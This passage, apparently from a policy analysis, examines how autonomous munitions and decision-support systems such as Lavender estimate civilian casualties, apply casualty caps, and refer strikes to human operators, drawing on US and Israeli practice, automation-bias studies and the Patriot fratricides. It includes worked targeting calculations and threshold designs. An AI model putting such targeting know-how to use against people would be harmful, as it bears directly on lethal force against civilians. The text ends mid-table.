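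In an invented example, 4,000 square feet of a block of flats lies within the outer half of the radius, with four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The estimate counts a quarter of the occupants, giving four casualties at night and one by day. If the limit is one, the analyst marks the target "day attack only". If the inner half of the radius reaches the building, the estimate counts all the occupants and rises to 16 at night and four by day, both above the limit. Moving the aim point a few metres can therefore quadruple the estimate.

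If every figure exceeds the limit, the estimate is "high" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. Only level 5 can produce a final "high" estimate. Some targets need higher-level approval even when the estimate is low, for example because a strike might release toxic chemicals.

The method does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot predict, and it ignores malfunctions and secondary explosions. It does not apply to most guns fired directly at a target, including the kinds on an AC-130 gunship. Aircrew or ground observers in a hurry may make a simpler "field" estimate, often verbally, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode. An autonomous munition would be in much the same position on every mission. The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders never to treat the level 5 figure as a precise casualty count.

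### The casualty cut-off value

The limit at level 5 was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017), an American major writing on targeting law, describes it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties per target that a decision-maker could approve. If the estimate exceeded that number, the decision moved to someone more senior, who could still approve the strike.

Adams also argues that wounded enemy fighters do not count as non-combatants and that the law does not protect them from incidental harm. On that view, a harm estimate for a strike on a gun could leave out the wounded soldiers beside it, although nobody could lawfully target them. Someone programming a weapon would have to decide whether to include them in the estimate.

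Defense Daily traces the cut-off value to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. According to Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who headed the Predator drone operations cell, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car, surrounded by four men whom Gersten's team took for bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said that nobody could prove it and stopped the shot, and Omar escaped. Some months later, the regional command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten says the purpose was largely to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders, so the cut-off value began as a way to permit strikes as well as restrain them.

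The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under President Obama, it was zero for most targets during much of the war against Islamic State, although commanders could accept more for important ones. Gersten gives the examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that broke a limit of zero, according to a military report.

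Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) described a greater tolerance for civilian deaths in April 2016, while Defense Daily dates the relaxation to the end of that year. Even before a formal change, officers could ask for a higher limit. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, to request a limit of 15, and says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Officers may have called only when they had a strong case, but requiring approval provides little restraint if it is always given.

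The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its method in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replies that without such a number, nobody has to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths.

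Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003, says the military hardly ever compared predicted deaths with actual ones, so no one knew how good the predictions were. A limit on predicted deaths is hard to defend if the predictions have no known error rate. The Pentagon answered that it was generally impractical to measure how much one estimation tool reduced casualties. But Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said such measurement was both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm had differed.

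A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a version of the instruction dated 31 July 2024. Public documents do not make clear whether that version restored a numerical limit.

### What a weapon would need to know

An autonomous weapon that applied a casualty limit alone would have to make the estimate in flight. The simplest calculation multiplies the area the warhead affects by the population density and by the average chance that a person there is hurt. With invented figures of a 25-metre radius, 2,000 people per square kilometre and a 0.3 chance of harm:

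```
area                 = π × 25²        ≈ 1,963 m²  ≈ 0.00196 km²
people in the area   = 0.00196 × 2,000  ≈ 3.9
expected casualties  = 3.9 × 0.3        ≈ 1.2
```

With a cap of one, the weapon refers this strike to a human. If the map showed only a third of the true density, the estimate would fall to 0.4 and the weapon would attack. If the map's figure stayed the same but the true density were three times as high, the strike would be expected to harm about 3.5 people.

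Errors of this size are quite possible. Garlasco says that planners in 2003 used old census figures for Iraq. War also empties some streets and crowds displaced families into others, and even in peacetime a school that is full at noon may be empty at midnight. The weapon's camera can correct the map only for people outdoors. A house with someone asleep inside looks the same on camera as an empty one, so seeing nobody is weak evidence that nobody is there.

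An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If people are spread independently of one another, an expected 1.2 casualties means about a 30% chance that nobody is hurt and a 12% chance that three or more are. But people often travel and wait together. A 2% chance of hitting a bus and harming all 45 people aboard gives an expected 0.9 casualties, which is within a cap of one. A commander could add a second limit on the probability of harming, say, ten or more people.

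The weapon also needs accurate data about its warhead. An effects radius of 35 metres instead of 25 almost doubles the estimate, to 2.3, because area grows with the square of the radius. The Joint Chiefs base their tables on rolling ground with soft soil, and warn that the radius can be significantly larger on flat, open terrain.

Walls and buildings may shield people, and American analysts leave fully shielded sites out of the casualty estimate. To do the same, a weapon would need data on where each wall is and whether it can stop the fragments. The Joint Chiefs require accredited software for automated shielding estimates because ordinary line-of-sight tools may misrepresent how warheads and fuses behave. If the weapon misclassifies a thin partition as a solid wall, it may leave a whole family out of its estimate.

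Secondary explosions are even harder to estimate, because they depend on materials that planners may not be able to see. On 17 March 2017, an American bomb weighing about 250 kilograms hit a building in west Mosul, Iraq, where two snipers were on the second floor. The bomb had a delayed fuse, a standard way to reduce collateral damage. According to the Pentagon, it set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

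This problem would often arise with a munition that targets army trucks, since a truck may carry blankets or artillery shells. If the munition cannot identify the cargo, it should use the larger radius or treat the harm as unknown and refer the case.

The estimate also depends on the target being the right one, although the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral-damage incidents result from misidentification. In the original example, the truck the munition struck had a confidence score of 0.97 and an estimated harm of zero. If the score was well calibrated, there was a 3% chance that the truck was civilian. If a civilian truck in that area would carry ten people and a direct hit would kill them all, the expected civilian harm was 0.3 deaths, even though nobody was standing nearby.

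### Fifty strikes under the cap

The American cut-off value applied to each target separately. Suppose an army releases fifty munitions with a cap of one, and each strikes a target where the expected harm is 0.9 civilians. Every strike is within the cap, but the expected total is 45 civilians harmed. If each munition checks only its own strike, none can detect that total, though a person who had to approve all fifty strikes might notice it.

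A cumulative limit keeps a running total for the mission:

```
if estimate > strike_cap:            return REFER
if total + estimate > mission_cap:   return REFER

total = total + estimate
return STRIKE
```

With a mission cap of five, the first five strikes bring the total to 4.5. The sixth would bring the total to 5.4, so the weapon refers that strike to a human. The per-strike cap is still necessary, because otherwise one strike could use up the whole mission cap.

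The munitions have to share one running total. If each of the fifty kept its own count and could destroy several targets, together they could reach 250. Sharing requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam. Without a link, the commander has to divide the allowance before launch. An equal division gives each munition 0.1, which is too little for any of these strikes. The commander could instead give five munitions an allowance of one each and restrict the other forty-five to strikes with an estimate of zero.

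A cumulative limit does not correct for errors in the population map. If all fifty munitions use a map that understates the population by a factor of three, the expected harm from the fifty strikes is 135 rather than 45, and the errors do not average out. Officers may also come to treat the unused part of the limit as harm they are free to cause. A mission with easy alternatives should end well below its cap, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm whatever cap they have set.

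### How a cap differs from proportionality

A strike can meet a casualty cap but violate the proportionality rule, or the reverse. The cap is a fixed limit on expected casualties, while the proportionality rule limits expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects in relation to the military advantage.

Suppose the munition finds an enemy truck broken down far behind the front, and striking it is expected to harm 0.9 civilians. That is below a cap of one, but destroying the truck would achieve almost nothing, so the strike could well be unlawful. It would also be unlawful if the munition could feasibly wait two minutes for the civilians to walk away. But a strike on a launcher about to fire a missile at a city could be lawful even if it is expected to kill three civilians.

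In its 2003 judgment in the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Well-informed people may still disagree about what is excessive. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh lives against military advantage differently.

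The Joint Chiefs treat casualty limits as policy and say their method does not change a commander's legal obligations. A low cap is still useful in practice because a person then makes the difficult comparisons. It can limit the weapon to strikes whose expected harm is so small that almost any real military advantage would outweigh it.

### Whether advantage can be fixed at activation

Even with a low cap, someone has to judge the military advantage, and lawyers disagree about whether a commander can do so before the weapon has found a target. The ICRC says the commander must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, including foreseeable changes in each target's military value. It thinks commanders can allow for such changes only under strict limits.

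Cherry and Johnson, who were serving American officers teaching law at the Naval War College, are more optimistic in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They compare an autonomous system with a platoon of Marines that receives a mission and the commander's intent, then chooses how to carry out the mission within set limits. They conclude that existing law and responsible national policies together provide enough control.

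The comparison is weakest when the value of a target changes. Suppose trucks are carrying ammunition for a dawn attack, and the enemy calls it off. Marines who heard the news would understand that the trucks now matter less, but a munition would keep using the value set at launch unless somebody sent it an update. The military advantage of a strike also depends on other strikes. Destroying the last two trucks of twenty may achieve much less than destroying the first two, or much more if they carry the only fuel.

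In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage by themselves. As a compromise, he suggested that an army could set a conservative maximum of civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank, and people could adjust it as the operation developed. The safest maximum is based on the lowest military value the target might have at any point in the mission. For an ordinary truck that value is close to zero, so the munition could operate alone only where almost no civilians were likely to be present. In practice this is near the ICRC's position, although Schmitt has a much more favourable view of the technology.

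When they joined Additional Protocol I, Britain and several other states declared that they would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, as the ICRC holds, all the strikes from one launch arguably belong to the same attack. A commander who adds up the military advantage from fifty strikes should then add up the civilian harm too, which is a legal reason for a cumulative limit on that harm.

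### Lavender and the casualty allowances in Gaza

Israel reportedly used casualty allowances on a large scale in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that identified suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes and dropped the bombs.

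According to the officers, Lavender rated most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It had been trained on data about known members, and it marked as many as 37,000 people. A check of several hundred names reportedly found about 90% to be correct. The army had no fixed cut-off for the rating, and lowering the cut-off produced more targets.

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Earlier American limits also varied with the importance of the target, but the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

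The army often bombed the men at home. The officers said it estimated how many civilians were inside by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that seemed to have left. If half seemed to have left, the army counted five people in a house that had held ten. That estimate may be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, since one might be empty while the next sheltered three displaced families. The officers said the army did not watch the homes to check.

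The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. It also said it assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm before each strike, and denied having a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes.

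The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers had often approved only strikes expected to endanger no civilians, had sometimes accepted up to five, and had rarely accepted ten or more. An order on 8 October limited strikes to endangering 500 civilians a day in total, but the army removed that limit two days later. Schmitt told the newspaper that officers might have taken the daily figure as a quota to reach. The army began to tighten its rules in November 2023.

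The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had complied with the law. The higher allowances are therefore better established than Lavender's exact role, which the army disputes and for which the main sources are anonymous officers. Without a cumulative limit, an allowance of 20 civilians per strike would permit a thousand strikes to kill 20,000 civilians in total.

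Later findings concern the results of the bombing more than the software. In June 2024, the United Nations human rights office published a study raising serious concerns about the proportionality of six Israeli attacks from late 2023, in which it had verified 218 deaths. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that named about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up roughly 17%. Some of the other dead may have been fighters whom Israel could not name. The army said the figures were incorrect. Neither finding shows how many people died because of a Lavender rating.

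### How an order can loosen the limits

In both countries, officers changed the limits without changing the law. Austin could raise a figure by telephone, and an Israeli order took effect on the first day of the war. With an autonomous weapon, raising the limit could require only replacing a 1 with a 20 in every munition's mission file. Engineers could require a senior commander's digital signature for each increase, make the increase expire after a day and keep a permanent record of it. These safeguards would make the decision visible but would not stop a senior commander who wanted a higher limit.

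An army can also loosen control without raising the casualty limit, by changing who may approve strikes or cutting the staff who study civilian harm. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to its inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026). Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the plan called for more thorough preparation, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the Trump administration had since lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

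In 2025, the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff read more reports, but losing the records makes it harder to compare forecasts of civilian harm with what happened.

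The inspector general evaluated the plan in May 2026 and found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the required measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes this failure as a breach of the department's own policy and of federal law.

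Senior officers had advised against the cuts, as Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, Rose told Fadel (2026) that the Pentagon had polled top commanders on three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, or abolishing the programme. The commanders unanimously objected. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

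The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the retreat from the programme contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, but a yearly total cannot separate the effect of the cuts from that of an increase in strikes. After such cuts, a weapon's casualty cap could stay at one while the population data behind each estimate grew older, and the weapon would approve strikes that better data would have led it to refer to a human.

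## Referral to a person: what individual authorisation requires

When branches cover half of a truck, the munition in the running example scores it only 0.82 and refers the case to a person. It keeps circling while the person decides whether to strike that particular truck. The referral is useful only if the person can find out what the software could not, and has the time and independence to disagree with it.

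### One case from referral to strike

Suppose the case reaches an operator at a headquarters 40 kilometres away. With invented details, the screen should show at least the following:

| Item | In this case |
|---|---|
| Reason for referral | Score of 0.82, below the minimum of 0.95 |
| Imagery | Live video, plus the 30 seconds before the referral |
| Other classes considered | Civilian truck 0.15, bus 0.03 |
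| Protected sites nearby | A clinic 240 metres to the north-east, from a list six hours old |
| Harm estimate | 0.1 civilians, from a pre-war population map |
| Time available | The munition can circle for another 11 minutes |

The reason for the referral affects where the operator should look. A low score calls for a closer look at the truck, while a high harm estimate calls for checking the houses and road around it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that designers should be required to give operators understandable information about how the machine processed its data and an explanation of why it proposes a target. A row of scores meets this requirement only minimally.

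The operator needs to be able to ask for more information. The munition could make another pass from the side where the branches are thinner, or switch to its thermal camera. Other questions have to go to people, such as whether an aid organisation has given notice of a convoy on that track. On the night of the World Central Kitchen strike, the liaison office was apparently still exchanging messages with the charity after the first missile hit. An open question of this kind should therefore block approval until someone answers it or the munition runs out of time.

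The operator also has to be free to refuse every option on the screen. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised simulated drone flights. A sound signalled that they had to take over, the video stopped ten seconds later, and they then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. Such a short deadline is unnecessary when a munition can circle for 11 minutes.

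The system should save the operator's name, answer and reasons, along with the images and score the operator saw, the version of the no-strike list, and any questions and replies. Without the images, an investigator could not tell whether the operator overlooked a red cross on the roof or never saw the roof.

An approval also has to expire, because the scene keeps changing. Suppose the warhead endangers people within 25 metres, the operator has checked that nobody is within 100 metres, and the munition needs 20 seconds to dive:

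```
a walker at 1.5 m/s reaches the danger area in  (100 − 25) ÷ 1.5 = 50 s
a car at 15 m/s reaches it in                   (100 − 25) ÷ 15  =  5 s
```

On a track that only walkers use, the munition has to start its dive within 30 seconds of the check. Beside a road, the approval would expire before the munition arrived, so the operator would have to check the road to a distance of 325 metres. If the munition loses sight of the truck, the approval should lapse at once, since the next truck it finds may be a different one.

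### Why silence has to mean hold fire

Individual authorisation differs from supervision with a veto, in which the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale of control from Noel Sharkey. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Level | Division of work | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
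| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | No attack |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort | The attack goes ahead |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks on goals set at activation | The attack goes ahead |

A referral works at L3, but at L4 a supervisor's silence may mean that they examined the target and agreed, were busy with another one, or never received the message. The weapon cannot distinguish between these, and if the radio link fails, L4 becomes L5 without anyone choosing it.

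The exclusions depend heavily on what the weapon does by default when no answer arrives. Suppose a munition cannot tell whether a vehicle is an ambulance and refers the decision to a person, but its software allows it to strike if no reply comes within a minute. Enemy jamming, a hill or a flat battery at headquarters could then cut the radio link and remove the exclusion for ambulances. If the default is to hold fire, the same failures would instead make the army lose a strike.

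### How thresholds set the workload

The minimum score also determines how many people an army needs. Suppose its munitions make 10,000 detections a day and refer 8% of them, and each case takes two minutes:

```
referrals      = 10,000 × 0.08  = 800
operator time  = 800 × 2 min    = 1,600 min  ≈ 26.7 hours
```

If each operator can work on cases for six hours of a shift, the army needs five operators a day. But detections arrive in bursts. If a quarter of the day's referrals come in one hour of fighting, seven operators have to work at once to keep up. A single operator handling all the day's cases in an eight-hour shift would have 36 seconds for each. According to early reports, Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider that account probably incorrect.

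An overloaded headquarters may be tempted to lower the minimum score. If a cut from 0.95 to 0.90 removed 300 of the 800 referrals, it would save ten hours of work, but the munitions could then strike those 300 objects without human review, provided the objects passed the other checks. With well-calibrated scores averaging 0.925, about 22 of the 300 identifications would be wrong.

The software can reduce the load more safely by holding fire on the least likely candidates, as the referral band described earlier allows, and by merging reports when four munitions have found the same truck. Otherwise the army has to hire more operators or fly fewer munitions.

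### How readily people follow a machine

A person who approves whatever the machine suggests adds a delay and a signature but little protection. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people play drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

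When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 in the second did so in 67.3%. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance, in the second. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Many participants changed an answer from civilian to enemy, though they were somewhat less willing to do this than the reverse.

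The task was a memory puzzle, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to model real target identification. Participants could not zoom in or ask for another pass, and their average confidence before hearing the robot's opinion was about 55 out of 100. It is reasonable for people who are close to guessing to follow an adviser who seems competent, so the percentages do not predict how trained operators would behave. But a referral resembles the task in that it gives a person an ambiguous image and a machine's opinion, often with no way to learn afterwards who was right.

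In 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After a first answer, the cadets received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn had run in nine countries in 2022.

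In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, the estimated probability of following wrong AI advice, from a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), whereas the description made almost no difference to the public.

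This is encouraging, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they knew more about AI than the comparison group, and they took the test three years later. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". In the full nine-country survey, over-reliance was highest among people with moderate knowledge of AI, so a short course might make operators overconfident.

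The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But they counted 516 cadet rounds, and all the easier rounds with AI advice would come to only about 524, so the count seems to include many rounds in which the advice confirmed an already correct answer. People do sometimes reject correct advice without good reason, however. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

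Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. A weapon that is usually right would gain credibility with its operators in the same way.

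Putting a human analyst between the machine and the operator might not solve this. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces when it supposedly came from AI and on 16.7 when it came from people, a difference that was not statistically significant. People get about a third of such faces wrong without help, so they would have agreed with the wrong guidance on about 13 anyway, and it misled them on roughly four or five more.

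Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the overall shift was large (*r* = 0.58). The share who changed was almost the same with the robot as with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered the question twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because they were asked again. Even so, a referral about excessive civilian harm should set out the expected harm and the military advantage without recommending an answer.

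When the doubt is about identification, the screen could show the video first and reveal the score only after the operator has recorded an answer. This would not eliminate deference to the score, because Holbrook's and Kahn's participants deferred even after answering first. But it would record every changed answer, and an army could require a second person to approve any change from "not a target" to "strike".

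Withholding the machine's opinion in some cases might also help. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI adviser that always gave financial advice with one that sometimes gave none. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. An experienced targeting officer who became more receptive in the same way would also be more likely to accept the machine's advice when it was wrong.

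In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve performance while people were alert, and fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. Shift lengths are therefore part of the design of a referral system.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence missile system shows what can happen when a person makes the final decision with very little information. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

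The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The object met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

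The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the incident had several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, the Patriot software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating in what investigators called autonomous mode. The term is misleading here because it refers to a battery working on its own, and the crew still launched the missile themselves.

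On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published findings on the Patriot's performance. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

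According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training was another cause. For 12 years, the army had trained the officers in charge to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly aircraft had atrophied.

The crew that shot down the Tornado formally made an individual decision about a single object, but they saw only a symbol that already contained the software's conclusion, not the aircraft itself. Their only independent check was a radio query, and they took the lack of a reply as evidence of a threat. Equipment fails, so silence was weak evidence, as the lack of markings is with an ambulance. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have achieved little without also giving them another source of information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and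 Kinoshita, 2024) studies army and navy air defence alongside accidents with cars and airliners, and recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training.

### When there is no link or no time

The military objection to referral is that it fails against the opponents who matter most, because a capable enemy will jam the link and a munition that transmits video may reveal its position. Some attacks leave no time for a person to answer. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second and detected at 6 kilometres arrives in 20 seconds, a sixth of the time allowed for one referral. A hurried approval might also be worth very little. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany fighter jets, warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly tagged as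 a threat.

The objection about speed is much weaker for attacks on ground vehicles. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres during a two-minute review, and a circling munition can follow it. For missile defence, the usual answer is an exception that allows the weapon to fire under supervision, because its targets carry no people. That exception has to be narrow, because the battery that fired on the Tornado was defending itself against what looked like a missile but was an aircraft with two people aboard.

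Jamming is a harder problem. A commander can choose missions that should produce few doubtful cases, such as a search for warships far from shipping lanes, or plan a route that brings the munition back within radio range. If neither works, the commander has to give up the doubtful strikes. In the workload example, losing the link completely would prevent at most 800 strikes out of 10,000 detections, and many of those 800 would turn out to be civilian vehicles. The munitions could still attack every target that passed all the checks.

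Armed forces have sometimes wanted more human control than their weapons allowed. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes an early version of the British Brimstone missile that could only search for targets by itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. The case shows that an air force valued this control, but the Taliban could not jam aircraft as a modern army can, so it does not show that the air force would keep the control against such an army.

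### Strict control by default, with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require more human control than a referral system does. They argue that human control has three purposes: to catch the machine's errors, to ensure that someone is answerable for a war crime, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Their default is L1 or L2, at which a person chooses every target. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules, which would set the level of control according to the weapon's task, surroundings and technical abilities.

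They suggest L4 for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles. L3 could be enough for targets that people mapped in advance, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts, because the person who approves the attack can check whether anyone is *hors de combat*. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour are all reasons for stricter control. They rule out L5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target can still be traced to a person.

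The alternative is one uniform rule for every weapon. It would be easier to teach, and nobody would have to argue over whether a particular desert is empty of civilians. The difficulty is finding a single rule that gives sensible results for very different weapons:

| Rule | Phalanx firing at a missile | Munition searching for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Control at the planning stage is enough, the Dutch government's approach | Allowed | Allowed |
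| A person must approve every strike | Ruled out in practice | Allowed with approval |
| Strict default with exceptions | Allowed under supervision, if states agree | Allowed if a person chooses the truck |

The first rule lets a munition over a town operate as freely as a gun firing at missiles out at sea, and the second would leave ships without that defence. The differentiated approach gives better results in these two cases.

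Its weakness is the condition "if states agree". Amoroso and Tamburrini want exceptions by consensus, so one government could block an exception for a rival's air defences. No naval power would sign a treaty that outlawed Phalanx until its rivals agreed to an exception. States would probably have to negotiate the main exceptions along with the treaty. The exceptions would also need careful wording. In their earlier paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed L4 for defending occupied sites and vehicles, which on its face could include a gun that fires at people approaching a base. The later version limits L4 to defence against objects.

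The ICRC's proposal would permit, under strict limits, any autonomous weapon that does not target people and is not unpredictable by design. Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead prohibit anything states had not expressly allowed, so a new kind of weapon would start out prohibited. They make a similar point about the Pentagon's directive, whose limits senior officials can override. Prohibition by default is safer if states are slow to react to new weapons, but the ICRC's approach is easier for states to accept.

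Under the strict default, an operator would have to choose even the truck that scored 0.97 on an open track before the munition could strike it. If the munitions in the workload example would otherwise have struck 400 objects a day on their own, the operators' daily workload would rise from 800 cases and almost 27 hours to 1,200 cases and 40 hours. The machine would be right in most of the additional cases, and people learn to stop checking a machine that is usually right. If an army adopted the strict default without limiting the number of munitions to what its operators could properly handle, they might approve more strikes while exercising less judgement.

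## What states have adopted and proposed

By December 2026, no treaty covered autonomous weapons as a class, although the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines covers one old type. States had agreed on some elements of a possible instrument and decided to continue talks until 2028. A few states had also published their own policies. Much of the debate was about how to word the limit on targets.

### Three ways to write the limit

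An exclusion list names the people and objects that a weapon may never strike under advance authorisation. A permitted list names the only things the weapon may strike, such as objects that are military by nature. A ban on targeting people covers only people, and other rules govern vehicles and buildings.

| Candidate | Exclusion list | Permitted list | Ban on targeting people |
|---|---|---|---|
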